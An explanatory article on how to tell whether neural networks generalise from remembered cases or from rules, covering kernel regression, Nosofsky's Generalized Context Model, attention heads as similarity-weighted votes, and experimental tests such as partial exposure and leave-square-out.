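# How to find out which remembered cases a neural network generalises from, and what it counts as similar

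## What it means for a model to generalise from cases

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The network generalises when it correctly answers inputs that were not among those examples. Some networks seem to do this by storing particular examples in some form and giving a new input the answer that went with similar old ones. Others behave as if they had extracted a rule from the examples and then discarded them. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over which method people use to sort objects into categories, and much of the mathematics comes from that argument.

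Two clerks at a post office counter must decide whether an envelope needs the higher postage. One weighs it and charges more above 100 grams. The other has no scale, so she recalls envelopes she has handled and charges what the most similar ones cost. The two usually agree, but they disagree about a large, light envelope if most of the large ones she remembers were heavy. If both had handled different envelopes last year, her answer today might be different, but his would be the same as long as he had still settled on 100 grams as the limit.

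A case is a particular remembered example, with its label or continuation, that can bear on the answer to a new input, called the test input. Psychologists call a case an "exemplar". A model's similarity relation is the function by which it scores how well a case matches a test input. In case-based generalisation, a model answers a test input from the answers of similar cases, as the clerk without a scale does. In rule-based generalisation, it answers from a compact condition that does not depend on which particular cases it saw, as her colleague does. A network could do some of each, or use one on familiar inputs and the other on strange ones.

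### The similarity-weighted vote

The simplest exact version of case-based generalisation is a vote. Every case votes for its own label, and the vote counts for more the better the case matches. Statisticians have had this since 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson each proposed the estimator that now carries both names:

$$\hat{y}(x^*) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x^* - x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_h(x^* - x_j)}$$

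Here $x^*$ is the test input, $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ cases, and $y_i$ is that case's label. $K$ is a kernel, a function that turns a pair of inputs into a similarity weight. The denominator makes the weights add up to one. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x^*-x_i\|^2/2h^2)$, where $\|x^*-x_i\|$ is the straight-line distance and $h$ is the bandwidth. As the bandwidth goes from small to very large, the prediction moves from almost exactly the nearest case's label towards the plain average of all the labels.

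Psychologists reached nearly the same formula from the study of people. Robert Nosofsky published the Generalized Context Model, or GCM, in 1986. It gives the probability that a person puts item $i$ into category $J$:

$$P(J\mid i)=\frac{\left(\sum_{j\in J}s_{ij}\right)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{K}\left(\sum_{k\in K}s_{ik}\right)^{\gamma}},\qquad s_{ij}=e^{-c\,d_{ij}^{\,p}},\qquad d_{ij}=\Big(\sum_{m}w_m\,|x_{im}-x_{jm}|^{r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

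It is easiest to read from right to left. $x_{im}$ is the value of item $i$ on feature $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight of that feature. The weights add up to one, so more attention to one feature means less to the others. The exponent $r$ sets the kind of distance. With $r=1$ the differences are added up feature by feature, and $r=2$ gives the straight-line distance. The similarity $s_{ij}$ falls as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows, at a rate set by the sensitivity $c$. The fall is exponential if $p=1$ and Gaussian if $p=2$. Finally, the model sums the similarities to all the cases in category $J$ and compares that sum with the sums for every category $K$. The exponent $\gamma$ sharpens the comparison; at $\gamma=1$ the probability is the category's share of the total similarity. If $r=p=2$ and $\gamma=1$, and members of $J$ have label 1 and everything else label 0, the GCM is the Nadaraya-Watson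 estimator with a Gaussian kernel, in a space whose axes the feature weights have stretched or shrunk.

Changing the feature weights alone can change which rate is more probable. For example, the clerk might judge envelopes by heaviness and size, each on a scale from 1 to 4, and remember two envelopes. One had heaviness 2 and size 2 and went at the standard rate. The other had heaviness 3 and size 4 and cost more. The new envelope, on the counter, has heaviness 2 and size 4. With $r=p=\gamma=1$, $c=2$ and feature weights of 0.5 each, the standard-rate envelope is at distance 1.0 and the more expensive one at 0.5. Their similarities to the new envelope are 0.135 and 0.368, so the standard rate has a probability of 0.27. If the clerk remembers the same two envelopes but the feature weights change to 0.9 for heaviness and 0.1 for size, the distances become 0.2 and 0.9, the similarities become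 0.670 and 0.165, and the probability of the standard rate rises to 0.80.

If the weight on heaviness is 1, size has no effect. A customer would then find it hard to tell the clerk who compares remembered cases from one who follows a rule about heaviness, which is why experimenters remove or rearrange cases instead of relying on the pattern of answers alone. The parameters can also be hard to tell apart. With only one case in each category, tripling $c$ has exactly the same effect as setting $\gamma$ to 3. Their effects differ only when a category holds several cases, because $\gamma$ acts after the similarities are summed.

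Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, tested the feature weights. His stimuli were 16 semicircles in four sizes, each with a radial line at one of four angles. One group of students learned to identify each figure, and from their confusions he worked out where the figures lay in a two-dimensional psychological space. Other groups learned to sort the same figures into two categories under four different schemes. When the categories depended on angle, figure 14 was a good test because the learners had received no feedback on it and it closely resembled a training case from Category 2. Overall similarity therefore places it in Category 2, but putting the weight on angle moves it towards Category 1.

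For each sorting task, Nosofsky kept the positions from the identification task and fitted only the sensitivity, one free feature weight and a response bias. He reported accurate predictions for all four schemes, and letting the feature weights differ between schemes was a key to that accuracy. His analysis covers only students who performed reasonably well (41 of 83 in the angle scheme). The method is still in use. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) uses the GCM to predict how people sort 120 igneous rocks into 10 categories, with a similarity space derived from a neural network that handles images and text.

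Neural networks usually turn match scores into voting weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose three cases have labels 1, 0 and 0, and match a test input with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the first case has label 1, so the answer is its weight, 0.665. If the scores were reversed, so that the first case got 0 and the last got 2, the answer would drop to 0.090, even though the cases and labels are the same. A complete list of what a model remembers is therefore not enough to predict its answer, because the same list can produce a yes or a no depending on the similarity relation.

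### One attention head computes such a vote

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token with a vector called an embedding. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. By the later layers, the vector may carry a good deal of information about the surrounding text as well as its own token.

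Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. From the running vector at each position a head computes three further vectors, using three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. At the position where an answer is due, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with each key, meaning that it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key in entries, and applies softmax. Its output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

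$$\text{output} = \sum_i \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_i$$

If the keys describe the cases and the values carry their labels, this is the similarity-weighted vote. To recover the numbers above, let the three keys be (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), let the values be 1, 0 and 0, and suppose the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$ is already done. A test input with query (1, 0) gets scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give the answer 0.665. One with query (0, 1) gets scores of 0, 1 and 2, which give 0.090.

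In *Supervised learning pays attention*, Craig and Tibshirani (2025) describe in-context learning as a weighted vote. In-context learning means performing a task specified by examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each example, called a demonstration, consists of an input and its label. Craig and Tibshirani place the embedding of each demonstration's input beside the embedding of its label, and give the test input a row of zeros in place of a label. An attention head then computes how strongly the test input attends to each demonstration and uses those attention weights to combine the rows. This sketch shows that a transformer can implement such a vote, but it covers only a single head. Real models stack many heads in many layers, so whether a given model relies on such a vote remains open.

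*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls Nadaraya-Watson regression an early precursor of attention. The main difference is that classical kernel regression measures similarity with a distance someone chose in advance, whereas attention learns the matrices that produce queries and keys during training. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the transformer as a smoother whose kernel the optimiser tunes to the training objective. Learned similarity can also be asymmetric. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, one word can match another strongly without a strong match in the other direction. In Craig and Tibshirani's example, "he" may attend to "Harvey" while "Harvey" attends more to "played".

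Dot products also differ from distances. Softmax attention gives the same weights as a Gaussian kernel when all the keys have equal length and the softmax temperature (the number that divides the scores) equals the squared bandwidth. The three keys above do not all have the same length. The keys (2, 0) and (1, 1) are both at distance 1 from the query (1, 0), but (2, 0) has the larger dot product with it. A Gaussian kernel gives these two keys equal weight, and the answer falls below one half.

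A head can also convert its scores into weights by some function other than softmax. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, study alternatives that give poor matches a weight of exactly zero, among them sparsemax and a milder relative, 1.5-entmax. They prove that with keys and queries of unit length these amount to kernel regression with kernels that reach zero at a finite distance. The same three keys and the query (1, 0) give:

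| Similarity relation | Weights of the three cases | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with softmax | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0.468 |
| Dot product with 1.5-entmax | 0.831, 0.169, 0 | 0.831 |
| Dot product with sparsemax | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Softmax gives every case some weight, so many irrelevant cases can together dilute the influence of the best match. Adding ten irrelevant cases, each with score 0 and label 0, to the original three lowers the answer from 0.665 to 0.350, even though the best match's score hasn't changed. Santos and colleagues call this dilution attention dispersion.

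For short vectors, the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$ makes the attention weights even more similar. With $d=64$ and every query and key of length 1, the best possible match gets only 1.28 times the weight of the worst. A head that singles out one case must therefore use longer vectors, and the original transformer design doesn't require these to have equal lengths. We therefore cannot assume that a trained head uses a Gaussian or any other textbook kernel without measuring it.

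Researchers test what a component or an input does by ablating it, which means removing or neutralising it to see what changes. In the running example, deleting the first case takes the answer from 0.665 to 0. The result for the second case depends on the method. Deleting it from the prompt raises the answer to 0.881, because softmax shares out its weight among the other cases. Keeping it in the prompt but setting its contribution to the average to zero leaves the answer at 0.665, because its label was already 0. Both methods count as ablation, so a report is hard to interpret unless it specifies the method.

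Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to find out what information that value carries. In this toy model, one run has the query (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), with the same three cases in both. Copying the second run's query vector into the first changes the answer from 0.665 to 0.090. The keys and values are the same in both runs, so the query vector evidently carries everything about the test input that affects the match.

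### Where the cases are and what there is to recover

The cases can be in any of three places, not only in the prompt, and their location determines how much of the work is done in advance.

Demonstrations in the prompt are the easiest to study, because they occupy known positions and an experimenter can edit them and read their keys and values while the model runs. An external memory is a separate store of embeddings with labels or continuations attached, which a program searches for entries close to the test input. An experimenter can also list and delete these entries, although the store may hold millions. Cases in the weights are much harder to study, because every training example adjusted the same shared weights and left no separate entry to look up. An experimenter can only estimate what difference an example made. Methods for doing this, called training-data attribution, score training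 examples by their effect on a given model output. A language model with a search tool may draw on its prompt, an external memory and its weights for a single answer.

Wherever the cases are, a full account of a case-based answer has to settle three things:

1. Which cases moved the answer?
2. By what similarity relation did they match the test input?
3. How did the model combine them?

You can get one of these right and know nothing about the others. A ranked list of influential training examples may include the correct cases without showing whether the model matched them by topic, wording or sentence length. The combination is a separate item on the list because a weighted average is only one option. A model might copy the label of the single best match, or count the labels of the ten best matches. It might also average value vectors that hold something other than labels, with later layers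 turning the result into an answer.

### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the notion of similarity explains very little, calling it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" (quoted on the blog Evolving Thoughts). Any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar conveys nothing. Once somebody names the respect, the word "similar" is unnecessary. If two envelopes both weigh 80 grams, for example, one can simply give the weight. The same objection applies to the claim that a network "answered from similar training examples", which is consistent with any answer the network could have given.

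The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agree in *Respects for Similarity* that similarity is a useful construct only if one can specify the respects in which two things are similar. They find it too narrow to confine similarity to hard-wired perception, and propose that comparing two things itself supplies many of the constraints on which respects count.

For a neural network the objection seems to me less damaging than it is for people, but the first person has no place here.

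We can inspect the computation a network uses to compare cases, so we don't need introspective reports, which are no guide to what it compares. In the GCM, the feature weights $w_m$ specify the respects in which cases are compared and how much each one counts. In an attention head, the respects are whatever affects the dot product of query and key. To meet Goodman's complaint, an account must therefore give the weights as well as the cases.

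Training can also make similarity depend on the features that matter for the task. Craig and Tibshirani build a prediction method in which two observations count as similar only if they share features, or combinations of features, that help to predict the outcome. They tried two such measures. One weighted each feature by its coefficient in a linear model. The other used a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, and measured similarity as the proportion of trees that place two observations in the same final group. The second did far better in their experiments, plausibly because it can account for a feature that matters only in the presence of another.

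A formula for similarity in hundreds of learned dimensions may still not help a reader understand why two cases count as similar. In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) observes that a user who doesn't understand this is unlikely to accept one case as an explanation of the other. He also points out that similar cases can be offered as an explanation for any model, even one that draws a single boundary through the data and consults no cases, because most models tend to give neighbouring inputs the same answer. A plausible list of neighbours is therefore no evidence that the model generalises from cases.

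Better evidence comes from prediction. Someone who knew a model's cases, its similarity relation and how it combines votes could work out its answer to a new test input before running it, much as Nosofsky reused positions from one task in four others. They could name changes that won't affect the answer, such as a change of size when all the weight is on heaviness. They could also predict that deleting the second case in the running example raises the answer to 0.881, and that the clerk will overcharge for large, light envelopes.

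They would also know what to expect when nothing in memory resembles the test input. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −98, −99 and −100 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, and the head returns the same 0.665 however poor the matches are. With a kernel that reaches zero at a finite distance, the vote is undefined when every case is out of range, because the weights become zero divided by zero, as Santos and colleagues note of one such scheme.

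## Testing for reliance on cases by removing or rearranging them

Experimenters can test whether a neural network follows a rule or compares new inputs with remembered cases by controlling which cases it has seen. They either arrange the cases so that the two methods give different answers, or remove the cases nearest to a test input and measure how far accuracy falls.

### The partial-exposure test

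Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted the first kind of test from cognitive psychology. Every object has two features, and only the first determines its label. Call the values of the first feature A and B, and those of the second X and W. The procedure has three steps:

1. Show the learner AX and AW with one label, and BW with another.
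2. Never show it BX.
3. Ask for the label of BX many times, and count how often the answer is BW's label.

AX and AW differ in the second feature but have the same label, so a learner looking for a rule should ignore that feature and give BX the same label as BW. A learner that compares whole objects has no clear answer, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

The result needs two controls. A learner may find one of the features easier to pick up, so in the cue-conflict condition the experimenter shows only AX and BW. Both features then predict the label equally well, and the learner's answer for BX shows which one it prefers. The zero-shot condition checks that the learner can use the first feature when the second has an unfamiliar value. The experimenter shows only AW and BW, so X is new to the learner. Dasgupta and colleagues subtract the accuracy under partial exposure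 from the accuracy in the zero-shot condition. Partial exposure adds only AX objects, which give a rule-based learner no reason to change its answer, so such a learner scores zero.

The networks they tried scored well above zero. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the second feature was whether a review contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, accuracy on the withheld combination was 84%. When the word appeared only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%, even though the training data was more varied. A network that had to tell men from women in photographs of faces also did better on blond men when the training set contained no blond women (75% against 60%).

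Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the test in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* to compare cases stored in the weights with cases given in the prompt. To test cases in the weights, they trained small transformers on AX, AW and BW with fixed labels and filled the prompt with irrelevant examples. These networks always gave BX the same label as BW, as a rule based on the first feature would. To test cases in the prompt, they first trained networks on sequences whose labels they reassigned every time, so that only the demonstrations could supply the answer. Given AX, AW and BW as demonstrations, these networks chose each of the two labels for BX about equally often. The prompt also included unrelated demonstrations with a third label, which the networks would have chosen too if they had been guessing.

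Language models behaved differently. Chan and colleagues gave them prompts saying, in effect, that red triangles and red squares are "hib" and blue squares are "fep", and then asked about a blue triangle. They measured rule-following as how much more often a model went by the predictive feature (here, colour) than it did with control prompts that left out the red squares. A model with 70 billion parameters (weights) showed a clear increase, whether colour or shape was predictive. The increase was smaller at 7 billion and close to zero at 1 billion.

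Chan and colleagues suspect that size matters because natural language contains many rule-like patterns that only larger models pick up. In support of this, they trained a small transformer on prompts in which the rule's answer was always correct, and it then also followed rules from its prompt. But these models date from 2022, so we can't assume that current ones would give the same results.

### How a case-based learner can pass for a rule-based one

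Nosofsky's GCM shows what a vote among cases would do in this test. With $r=p=\gamma=1$, the similarity of two objects is a product with one factor for each feature on which they differ. Let $s_1$ be the factor for the first feature and $s_2$ the factor for the second. BX then has similarity $s_1$ to AX, $s_1s_2$ to AW and $s_2$ to BW, so

$$P(\text{BW's label}\mid BX)=\frac{s_2}{s_1+s_1s_2+s_2}$$

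If both factors equal $s$, this comes to $1/(2+s)$. A sensitivity $c$ of 2 and feature weights of 0.5 each give $s=0.37$ and a probability of about 0.42. The probability is below one half because AW still adds a small amount to the other label's total, even though it has nothing in common with BX.

If all the weight is on the first feature, differences in the second don't matter, so $s_2=1$. At $c=2$, $s_1$ is 0.135 and the probability rises to 0.787. At $c=4$, $s_1$ is 0.018 and the probability is 0.965. The table gives the same calculation for the controls. Its figures come from applying Nosofsky's formula to the design, not from either paper.

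| Cases shown before BX | Equal weights, $c=2$ | First feature only, $c=2$ | First feature only, $c=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX, BW (cue conflict) | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| AW, BW (zero shot) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| AX, AW, BW (partial exposure) | 0.422 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| AX, AW, BW, with BW shown twice | 0.594 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

The learner in the last column keeps and consults every case, yet it looks rule-based because the gap between zero shot and partial exposure, which Dasgupta and colleagues measure, is less than 0.02. Training could well produce such feature weights, since Nosofsky found that people's feature weights shift to suit the categories they are learning. So a learner that compares cases using well-chosen feature weights would also give the "completely rule-based" answers that Chan and colleagues got from information stored in the weights of small transformers.

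Their result for the large language model is harder to explain, because a vote with fixed feature weights can't produce the increase over the control that they observed. In every column, partial exposure gives a lower figure than cue conflict, because AW votes for the other label. Weights that change once AW has shown the second feature to be irrelevant can produce an increase, for example from a probability of 0.500 to 0.787. The observed increase is good evidence that the extra demonstration changed how the model used the features, but it doesn't show that the model stopped comparing cases.

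How often each case appears also matters. Chan and colleagues showed the networks BW twice as often as the other objects in their synthetic experiments, to make the labels equally frequent, and they report the same pattern of results without the repetition. A learner with equal weights that adds up similarities would have gone from 0.422 without the repetition to 0.594 with it. One that compares only the best match for each label would have stayed at 0.5. If "the same pattern" means an even split both times, these networks were probably not adding up similarities.

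A single test input cannot show whether a network is following a rule or generalising from well-weighted cases. Telling these apart requires testing many inputs and comparing the whole pattern of answers with explicit models of both kinds.

### Weights against context since 2022

The evidence is mixed on whether networks always draw rules from their weights and compare cases in their prompts. Before Chan and colleagues' study, Dasgupta and colleagues had found that networks tended to generalise from cases when they learned through their weights. The two studies used different networks, stimuli and training, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

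Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, also tested withheld combinations and found nearly the opposite. Their networks had to place coloured animals on a grid of 25 locations, where colour determined one coordinate and the kind of animal determined the other. The networks were given nine of the 25 pairs, which filled one row and one column. A transformer trained on these nine pairs by updating its weights learned them but failed on the other 16. A transformer first trained on many tasks of this type placed the other 16 almost perfectly from nine demonstrations in its prompt. The older language models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also did well without training on the task.

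Each pair has its own location, so the network can't succeed here by copying the location of the most similar case. It could still succeed without a rule by taking one coordinate from a case of the same colour and the other from a case of the same animal, which amounts to two lookups with different feature weights. Russin and colleagues also rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates, and accuracy when learning from the prompt fell sharply. Two lookups would fail in the same way, because matching only the colour or only the animal no longer gives a complete coordinate.

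Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large pretrained models the same new information either in the prompt or by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of data). Fine-tuned models can generalise surprisingly narrowly and may, for instance, fail to reverse a relation they have learned. In some cases, models generalised more broadly from information in the prompt. This suggests that the contrast in the small synthetic transformers won't carry over to language models in general, though it doesn't show which kind of learner was at work.

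### The leave-square-out test

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, removed cases instead of arranging them. They used five kinds of arithmetic problem, each with two inputs $a$ and $b$:

- ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99
- addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113
- addition in base 9
- the formula $a+2b+3$
- a word problem about how many chickens and rabbits have a given number of heads and legs

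For each kind, they laid out all the problems on a grid, with $a$ along one side and $b$ along the other. They fine-tuned a language model, usually the small GPT-2, on a random 70% of the grid and tested it on the rest. Then they started again, withholding a square block and training on everything outside it. They made sure that every number in the block still occurred somewhere in the training set. Finally, they mapped the accuracy inside the block.

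In ordinary addition, the block contained the problems in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, which is 441 of about 10,000. Under the random split, the model answered every test problem correctly. When the block was withheld, the model had more training data than under the random split, over 95% of the grid, but it was right only near the edges of the block and failed in the middle, leaving a "hole". The hole disappeared when the block was 10 wide, and accuracy fell as the block grew. Moving the block, extending the range of numbers to 500 and evening out how often each digit occurred each still left a hole.

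Hu and colleagues conclude that the model depended on nearby training problems. They also ran a version of the experiment on prompts, using GPT-3.5 and addition in base 9. Each prompt held ten worked examples, five that differed from the test problem in a single digit and five chosen at random. They masked every subset of each group of five. The similar examples contributed more than the random ones in all 14 test problems, though Hu and colleagues had chosen these problems because the worked examples helped so much with them.

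They then tried to teach models to use a rule, with a method they call rule-following fine-tuning. The prompt contains a short program for adding two numbers digit by digit, and the model learns to write out each line as it applies it, along with the current values of the variables. After GPT-3.5 was trained this way on 100 sums of numbers with one to five digits, its accuracy was still over 95% on 12-digit numbers. Copying the answers to similar sums can't explain this result, because the training numbers were all much shorter.

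However, the procedure that generalises is one the model writes out in full. The remaining errors came mostly from small operations, such as removing the last digit from a list. A model could still carry out each of these operations by recalling similar steps. Hu and colleagues accept a version of this point. They note that column addition by hand also relies on memorised sums of single digits, and they count a method as rule-based if it needs only a limited set of such facts.

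### Does a hole prove that the model uses cases?

A hole shows that the model has not learned one rule that covers the whole grid, but it doesn't prove that the model answers from cases. A flexible curve fitted to points around a gap can be badly wrong in the middle of the gap without storing any of the points. Hu and colleagues define case-based reasoning by its sensitivity to removed examples, and say they don't mean a literal search through stored cases. A hole is enough to show case-based reasoning in their sense. If case-based generalisation means answering from the answers of similar cases, testing for it also requires looking at the model's errors.

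The errors suggest something in between. In one experiment, the model wrote out its working digit by digit before answering, and the holes became triangles. It could add 42 and 43, but not 47 and 48. The second sum needs 4 + 4 plus a carried 1 in the tens column, and every example of that step was in the removed block. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B from scratch on base-9 addition with larger numbers. It correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388, but gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400, and 501 instead of 801 for 400 + 401.

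Hu and colleagues take this as reliance on closely related cases, but to me it looks more like column addition with one fact missing than like a vote among neighbours. The last two digits are right both times, and 500 is far from 788. The removed block contained every problem in which both numbers begin with 4, so the model was never trained on 4 + 4 in the leading position.

The absence of a hole is just as hard to interpret. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, no obvious hole appeared. They suggest that they may have removed the wrong cases, or that the model had already seen such sums. But if a hole counts as evidence for case-based generalisation, and its absence means only that the wrong cases were removed, then no result could count against it. Their next experiment was more useful because its result could have counted for or against it. They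 replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, and the hole came back. A model that had learned base-9 addition in general should have been unaffected by the change. In GPT-3.5 the effect was much weaker, with 97.5% accuracy inside a large block against 99.98% under a random split.

The other side's best example comes from work on modular addition, where the count starts again after reaching a fixed number, as on a clock face. Hu and colleagues report that earlier researchers found small transformers doing this by representing each number as an angle and adding the angles with trigonometric functions. The networks arrive at this method through "grokking", in which accuracy on new problems rises long after the network has fitted its training data. Hu and colleagues repeated one such experiment, on addition modulo 59, but withheld a block of about 8% of the problems. All five networks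 they trained this way still showed holes, even though random splits had given 100% accuracy with less training data.

This shows that whether a network learns the method depends on its training examples, but not that it still relies on those examples once it has learned the method. Leave-square-out compares two separately trained networks, and the one trained on a random split might be using a rule alone, without any remembered examples.

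The angles also change which cases are close. If each step of 1 moves a number 6/59 of the way round the circle, then 29 and 30 are 6/59 of a turn apart, but 29 and 39 are only 1/59 apart, because ten steps go once round and 1/59 further. The withheld block ran from 21 to 37, so 39 stayed in the training data. A network that matched cases by this angle would still have close cases for a problem in the middle of the block, and might show no hole.

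*FANformer* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran this test with a transformer, also called FANformer, whose attention heads compute queries, keys and values partly from sines and cosines of the incoming vector. The researchers fine-tuned a version with about a billion parameters, and OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer of similar size, on addition modulo 113 and on the formula $a+2b+3$. Both models fitted the training data almost perfectly. OLMo-1B's accuracy dropped to nearly zero in the middle of the block left out of training, while FANformer showed no obvious hole in either task.

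Dong and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to learn rules. Both models were trained on the same problems, so the comparison shows that a missing block doesn't always produce a hole. But sines and cosines make a periodic rule easier to learn and also bring different cases close together, so the rerun can't distinguish learning a rule from relying on nearby cases.

### A pattern that similarity gets wrong

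A better test would use a problem on which no weighting of the features gives the right answer. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026), a preprint from the company Kortical, describes one. A small transformer predicts how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes from step to step. A cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of ones among itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withholds the correct output for one of them throughout training. However, a wrong guess for that pattern causes errors in later predictions on which the network does receive feedback.

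Changing any one cell in a pattern reverses the answer. The three patterns closest to the withheld one therefore all have the wrong label, as does the one that differs in all three cells, and the three that differ in two cells have the right label. If each difference multiplies similarity by $s$, the wrong label gets $3s+s^3$ and the right one $3s^2$. At $s=0.37$ the right label has only 26% of the total. Changing the feature weights doesn't help. With a separate factor for each cell, the wrong label's lead is

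$$1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)$$

which is positive whenever any of the factors is above zero. A case-based learner that compares these raw patterns must therefore fail, however it weights them.

Gray's transformers sometimes recovered the missing output. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had done so. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first. So transformers can go beyond similarity between inputs, at least when later steps provide indirect evidence, but this result doesn't show how often large language models do so. The network may also still match cases internally, since by the last layer some similarity-based methods could classify the withheld pattern correctly from its internal vectors. But by then the network had already done the computation that comparing inputs could not do.

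### Choosing a test for each store of cases

Partial exposure is the obvious first test for cases in the prompt. It needs no training, only a few hundred short prompts in several wordings, and the cue-conflict control takes little more work. Masking demonstrations takes more runs. With two groups of five demonstrations, masking every subset within each group takes 62 prompts per test problem, and masking every subset of all ten would take 1,023.

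A form of leave-square-out works well with an external memory, because the experimenter can delete all the entries within some distance of a test input, run the model again and then restore them, without retraining anything. But the network that computes the embeddings may have trained on the same items, in which case its weights will still hold a trace of them after the entries are deleted.

Testing reliance on cases stored in the weights takes the most computation, because every new arrangement requires another training run. The runs are small for GPT-2 and 10,000 short sums, but each of the synthetic experiments by Chan and colleagues took 200,000 training steps on 16 specialised processor cores and four graphics cards. They didn't test generalisation from the weights of the large language models, because that would have meant controlling the training data and retraining at full scale.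 Fine-tuning takes far less computation, but the model may already know the withheld answers, as Llama-2-7B perhaps did. Replacing digits with letters is an easy way to check for that. Where retraining is practical, the same runs can later be used to check a method of training-data attribution.

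## Comparing a model's answers with those of explicit case-based and rule-based models

Removing or rearranging cases usually means retraining the network. Another kind of test avoids this by comparing the network's answers with those of two simple programs, one that generalises from cases and one that applies rules. The experimenter fits both programs to the network's training data, finds new inputs on which they disagree, and counts how often the network's answer matches each. Suppose a third clerk starts work at the post office counter. The first two disagree only about large, light envelopes, so her prices for those can show whose method she uses.

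Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* that case-based and rule-based models give the same answers on very regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement. Much of English grammar therefore can't show which kind of model a neural network resembles, so the researchers studied a less regular pattern, how adjectives turn into nouns. "Available" becomes "availability" and "selfish" becomes "selfishness", but adjectives ending in -ive or -ous can take either -ity or -ness.

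### Invented adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model from 2021, because its training text, the Pile, is public. Their case-based model, Nosofsky's GCM, stored the adjectives from the Pile with their nouns, compared each new adjective with all of them, and chose the noun ending with the higher total similarity.

The rule-based model was the Minimal Generalization Learner (MGL), which Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had earlier applied to English past tenses. It starts from single pairs of words and repeatedly merges pairs that share sounds. For example, it might merge "creative" and "creativity" with "sensitive" and "sensitivity" into a rule that adds -ity after -tive. It scores each rule by how often the rule holds in the vocabulary, then gives a new word the ending from the highest-scoring rule that applies. In the Pile, 4,508 of the 6,946 nouns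 from -ive adjectives end in -ity, so a rule that always added -ity after -ive would hold about 65% of the time. A narrower rule with a higher score would override it.

Each program came in two versions. The type-based version counted every distinct word once. The token-based version counted every occurrence, so frequent words had more influence. ("Token" here means an occurrence of a word, not a piece of text that a transformer reads.)

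Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 adjectives for each of four endings, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns that could be formed from them occurred in the Pile. They counted whichever noun GPT-J gave the higher probability, the one in -ity or the one in -ness, as its choice. They repeated this with 12 prompts, from a bare "Noun:" to an explicit instruction, and averaged the results. The table gives the proportion of GPT-J's choices that each program matched.

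| Ending | MGL, types | MGL, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The first two rows have the highest figures, but they don't help us choose between the programs. All four versions always gave -ity after -able and -ness after -ish, and a program that looked only at the ending would have scored the same. GPT-J's only exceptions for -ish were "turgeishity" and "prienishity", both with the same prompt. No -ish adjective in the Pile has a noun in -ity, so neither program could have predicted them.

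For the two variable endings, the token-based GCM came closest to GPT-J. On -ous, it matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices, against 65.7% for the better version of the MGL, a difference significant at the 5% level. On -ive, it matched 68.8% against 66.2%, which was not a significant difference.

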